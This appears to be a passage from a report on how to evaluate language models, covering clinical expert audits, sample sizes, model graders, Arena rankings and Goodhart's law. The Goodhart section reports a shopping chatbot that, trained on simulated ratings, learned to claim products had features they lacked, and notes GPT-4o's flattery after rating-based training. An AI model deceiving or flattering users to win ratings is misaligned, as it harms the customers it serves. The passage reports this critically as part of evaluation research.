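Experts can check a sample of a model's work for errors that its users miss. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 patient visits at Penda Health, a group of clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a GPT-4o-based tool that warned them about possible mistakes. Independent physicians reviewed visit records and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Several of the researchers work at Penda or OpenAI.

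Every clinician who answered a survey believed the tool had improved their care. The audit supports that belief and estimates the size of the improvement. But in follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of other patients. The difference was not statistically significant. The reduction in errors found by the audit may help patients only slightly, or the follow-up question may have been too crude to detect the benefit.

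An audit has to be large to find rare problems. Penda reviewed 100 random cases from an earlier version of the tool and found no harmful advice in the 99 it could assess. With 95 percent confidence, this rules out only harm rates above about 3 percent. At more than 1,000 visits a day, a 3 percent rate could mean 30 harmful answers daily.

Comparing two models takes even more work. To have a good chance of telling a 1 percent error rate from a 2 percent one, experts would need to review about 2,300 conversations for each model. If three experts each spent five minutes on every conversation, reviewing both models would take a combined 1,150 hours of their time.

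Three experts may not agree, either. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), groups of three clinicians rated chatbot conversations about teenagers' mental health. Their agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Language models can review far more conversations than people can, but their estimates can be too high or too low. At Penda, GPT-4.1 estimated a 22 percent reduction in treatment errors, while the physicians estimated 13 percent.

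In *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, a study of chatbots for rheumatology patients, a language model rated only 21.9 percent of answers as ready for patients, while two rheumatologists who checked a sample rated a much larger share highly. Researchers therefore need experts to grade some of the answers, so that they can measure the grading model's errors before relying on it for the rest.

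### Before and after a fault becomes public

People may use a model heavily because they accept its errors or because they don't know about them. A company's announcement of a fault can help distinguish these explanations. If many users leave once they learn the error rate, their earlier use wasn't evidence that they accepted it.

No published study appears to have tested this for a language model. The main difficulty would be separating the effect of an announcement from the ordinary decline in a model's use. A typical leading model on OpenRouter loses about 21 percent of its share of spending in four weeks. If a model lost 30 percent of its share in the four weeks after an announcement, its share would be only about 11 percent lower than expected. Researchers would need to compare the model with similar ones that had no bad news at the time.

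Sharma and colleagues faced a related problem when they tracked users' ratings of Claude over a year. Conversations that could weaken a user's judgment became more common after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers did not attribute the rise to the new models, because the kind of people who rated conversations may also have changed.

This design takes little extra work for anyone who already has daily usage data, but it works only for faults that become public. Companies often announce a fault after fixing it, which gives users less reason to leave. A drop in usage could also depend more on press coverage than on how serious the fault was.

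### Rankings for different users

Even with better evidence about each model, people still have to decide how much weight to give different tasks. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets users set these weights themselves. They sorted 135,634 Arena votes into 400 topics, and a user can choose the topics she cares about, give some of them double weight and read example prompts. The tool then ranks the models using only the votes on the chosen topics.

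The choice of votes matters because the full set contains an odd mixture of prompts. About 30 percent concern software or AI. More than 1,000 are greetings, and voters picked a winner in 79 percent of those comparisons, although the answers were often nearly the same. Removing such votes can change the ranking for a particular user. For example, MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall but first in mathematics.

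Ten people with experience of AI tried the tool in 45-minute sessions. One had thought Claude Opus was the best model but found Gemini Pro ahead on the chosen topics. Another ignored a model's 100 percent win rate because it was based on too few votes. The study did not test whether the tool led people to better models. A user can also choose topics that favor the model she already likes. New weights can't correct the votes, so a ranking for mathematics still includes the many votes for wrong answers.

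Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, propose using several rankings instead of one. They fitted 389 Bradley–Terry rankings to Arena votes, most for a particular language, task or combination of the two. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gave the winning model at least a chosen probability of winning. Their simplest method first picks the ranking that covers the most votes, then the one that covers the most of the remaining votes, and so on. Five rankings covered more than 96 percent of votes, compared with 21 percent for the single overall ranking.

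Much of the gain could come from the method rather than from voters falling into five groups. A vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicted it. If one ranking puts model A far above model B and another does the reverse, together they cover every vote between A and B, even if the voters chose at random. Some rankings also rest on as few as 50 votes for 52 models, so they have the same weakness as rankings of individual voters. A fairer test would pick a ranking from the language and task alone, then measure how well it predicts new votes.

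The idea may still be useful to a company with varied customers. Moondra and colleagues estimate that a well-chosen set of six models covers twice as many votes as the top six models in the overall ranking, which may all be good at the same things. But the company would have to test and maintain every model in the set, and decide which one should handle each request.

### When the measure becomes the target

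Any of these measures can lose its value once developers train models to score well on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose that users' ratings equal a model's quality plus its flattery, and that the two are unrelated. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 across models and flattery has one of 0.2, the correlation between ratings and quality is 0.98. Developers then start to compete on ratings, and some find flattery easier to add than quality. If the standard deviation of flattery rises to 2, the correlation drops to 0.45, even though users rate models in the same way as before.

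Liang and colleagues observed something similar when they trained their shopping chatbot on immediate ratings from a language model playing the customer. As training continued, satisfaction rose but the customer's actual benefit fell, until buying nothing would have been better. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

Their experiment with real people suggests that the same kind of rating can be better evidence about some models than others. People's first ratings were significantly correlated with how much they had benefited for the chatbot trained on later ratings, but not for the one trained on immediate ratings. OpenAI had a comparable problem with GPT-4o after it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training.

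A service can optimize for usage without changing the model. *SAGE* (2026) describes a chatbot service in which software writes new versions of the chatbot's instructions. The service tests up to three of them on users for about 48 hours, keeps the version that brings the most people back the next day, and repeats the process. Each version must first pass a clinical review, which should exclude obviously harmful instructions. But after many rounds, a high return rate would be weak evidence that the chatbot helps people, because the service has selected instructions for their return rate.

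Developers can protect a measure by not using it to train models or choose which version to release. For example, a company that trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could reserve expert audits for checking the finished model. If it keeps revising the model until the audit results improve, it is optimizing for the audit too.

### Which source for which question

| Question | Best source | Main error |
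|---|---|---|
| Capability: can the model do difficult work? | Private benchmarks with tasks like the user's own, plus expert review of some results | The tasks or the grading may differ from what the user needs |
| Value for money: is it worth its price? | Spending by customers who have compared several models and check the results | Defaults, discounts and the cost of switching also affect spending |
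| Pleasantness: do people like using it? | Blind votes, or random assignment inside a product | First impressions may fade, and an average hides differences in taste |
| Reliability: does it work every time? | Repeated runs of the same tasks, plus checks on whether the work lasts | Rare or delayed failures may not appear in the sample |
| Honesty: is it accurate, open about ignorance and free of flattery? | Tests that penalize wrong guesses, paired prompts that reveal flattery, and expert audits | Many real questions have no agreed answer, and models may treat regular users differently |
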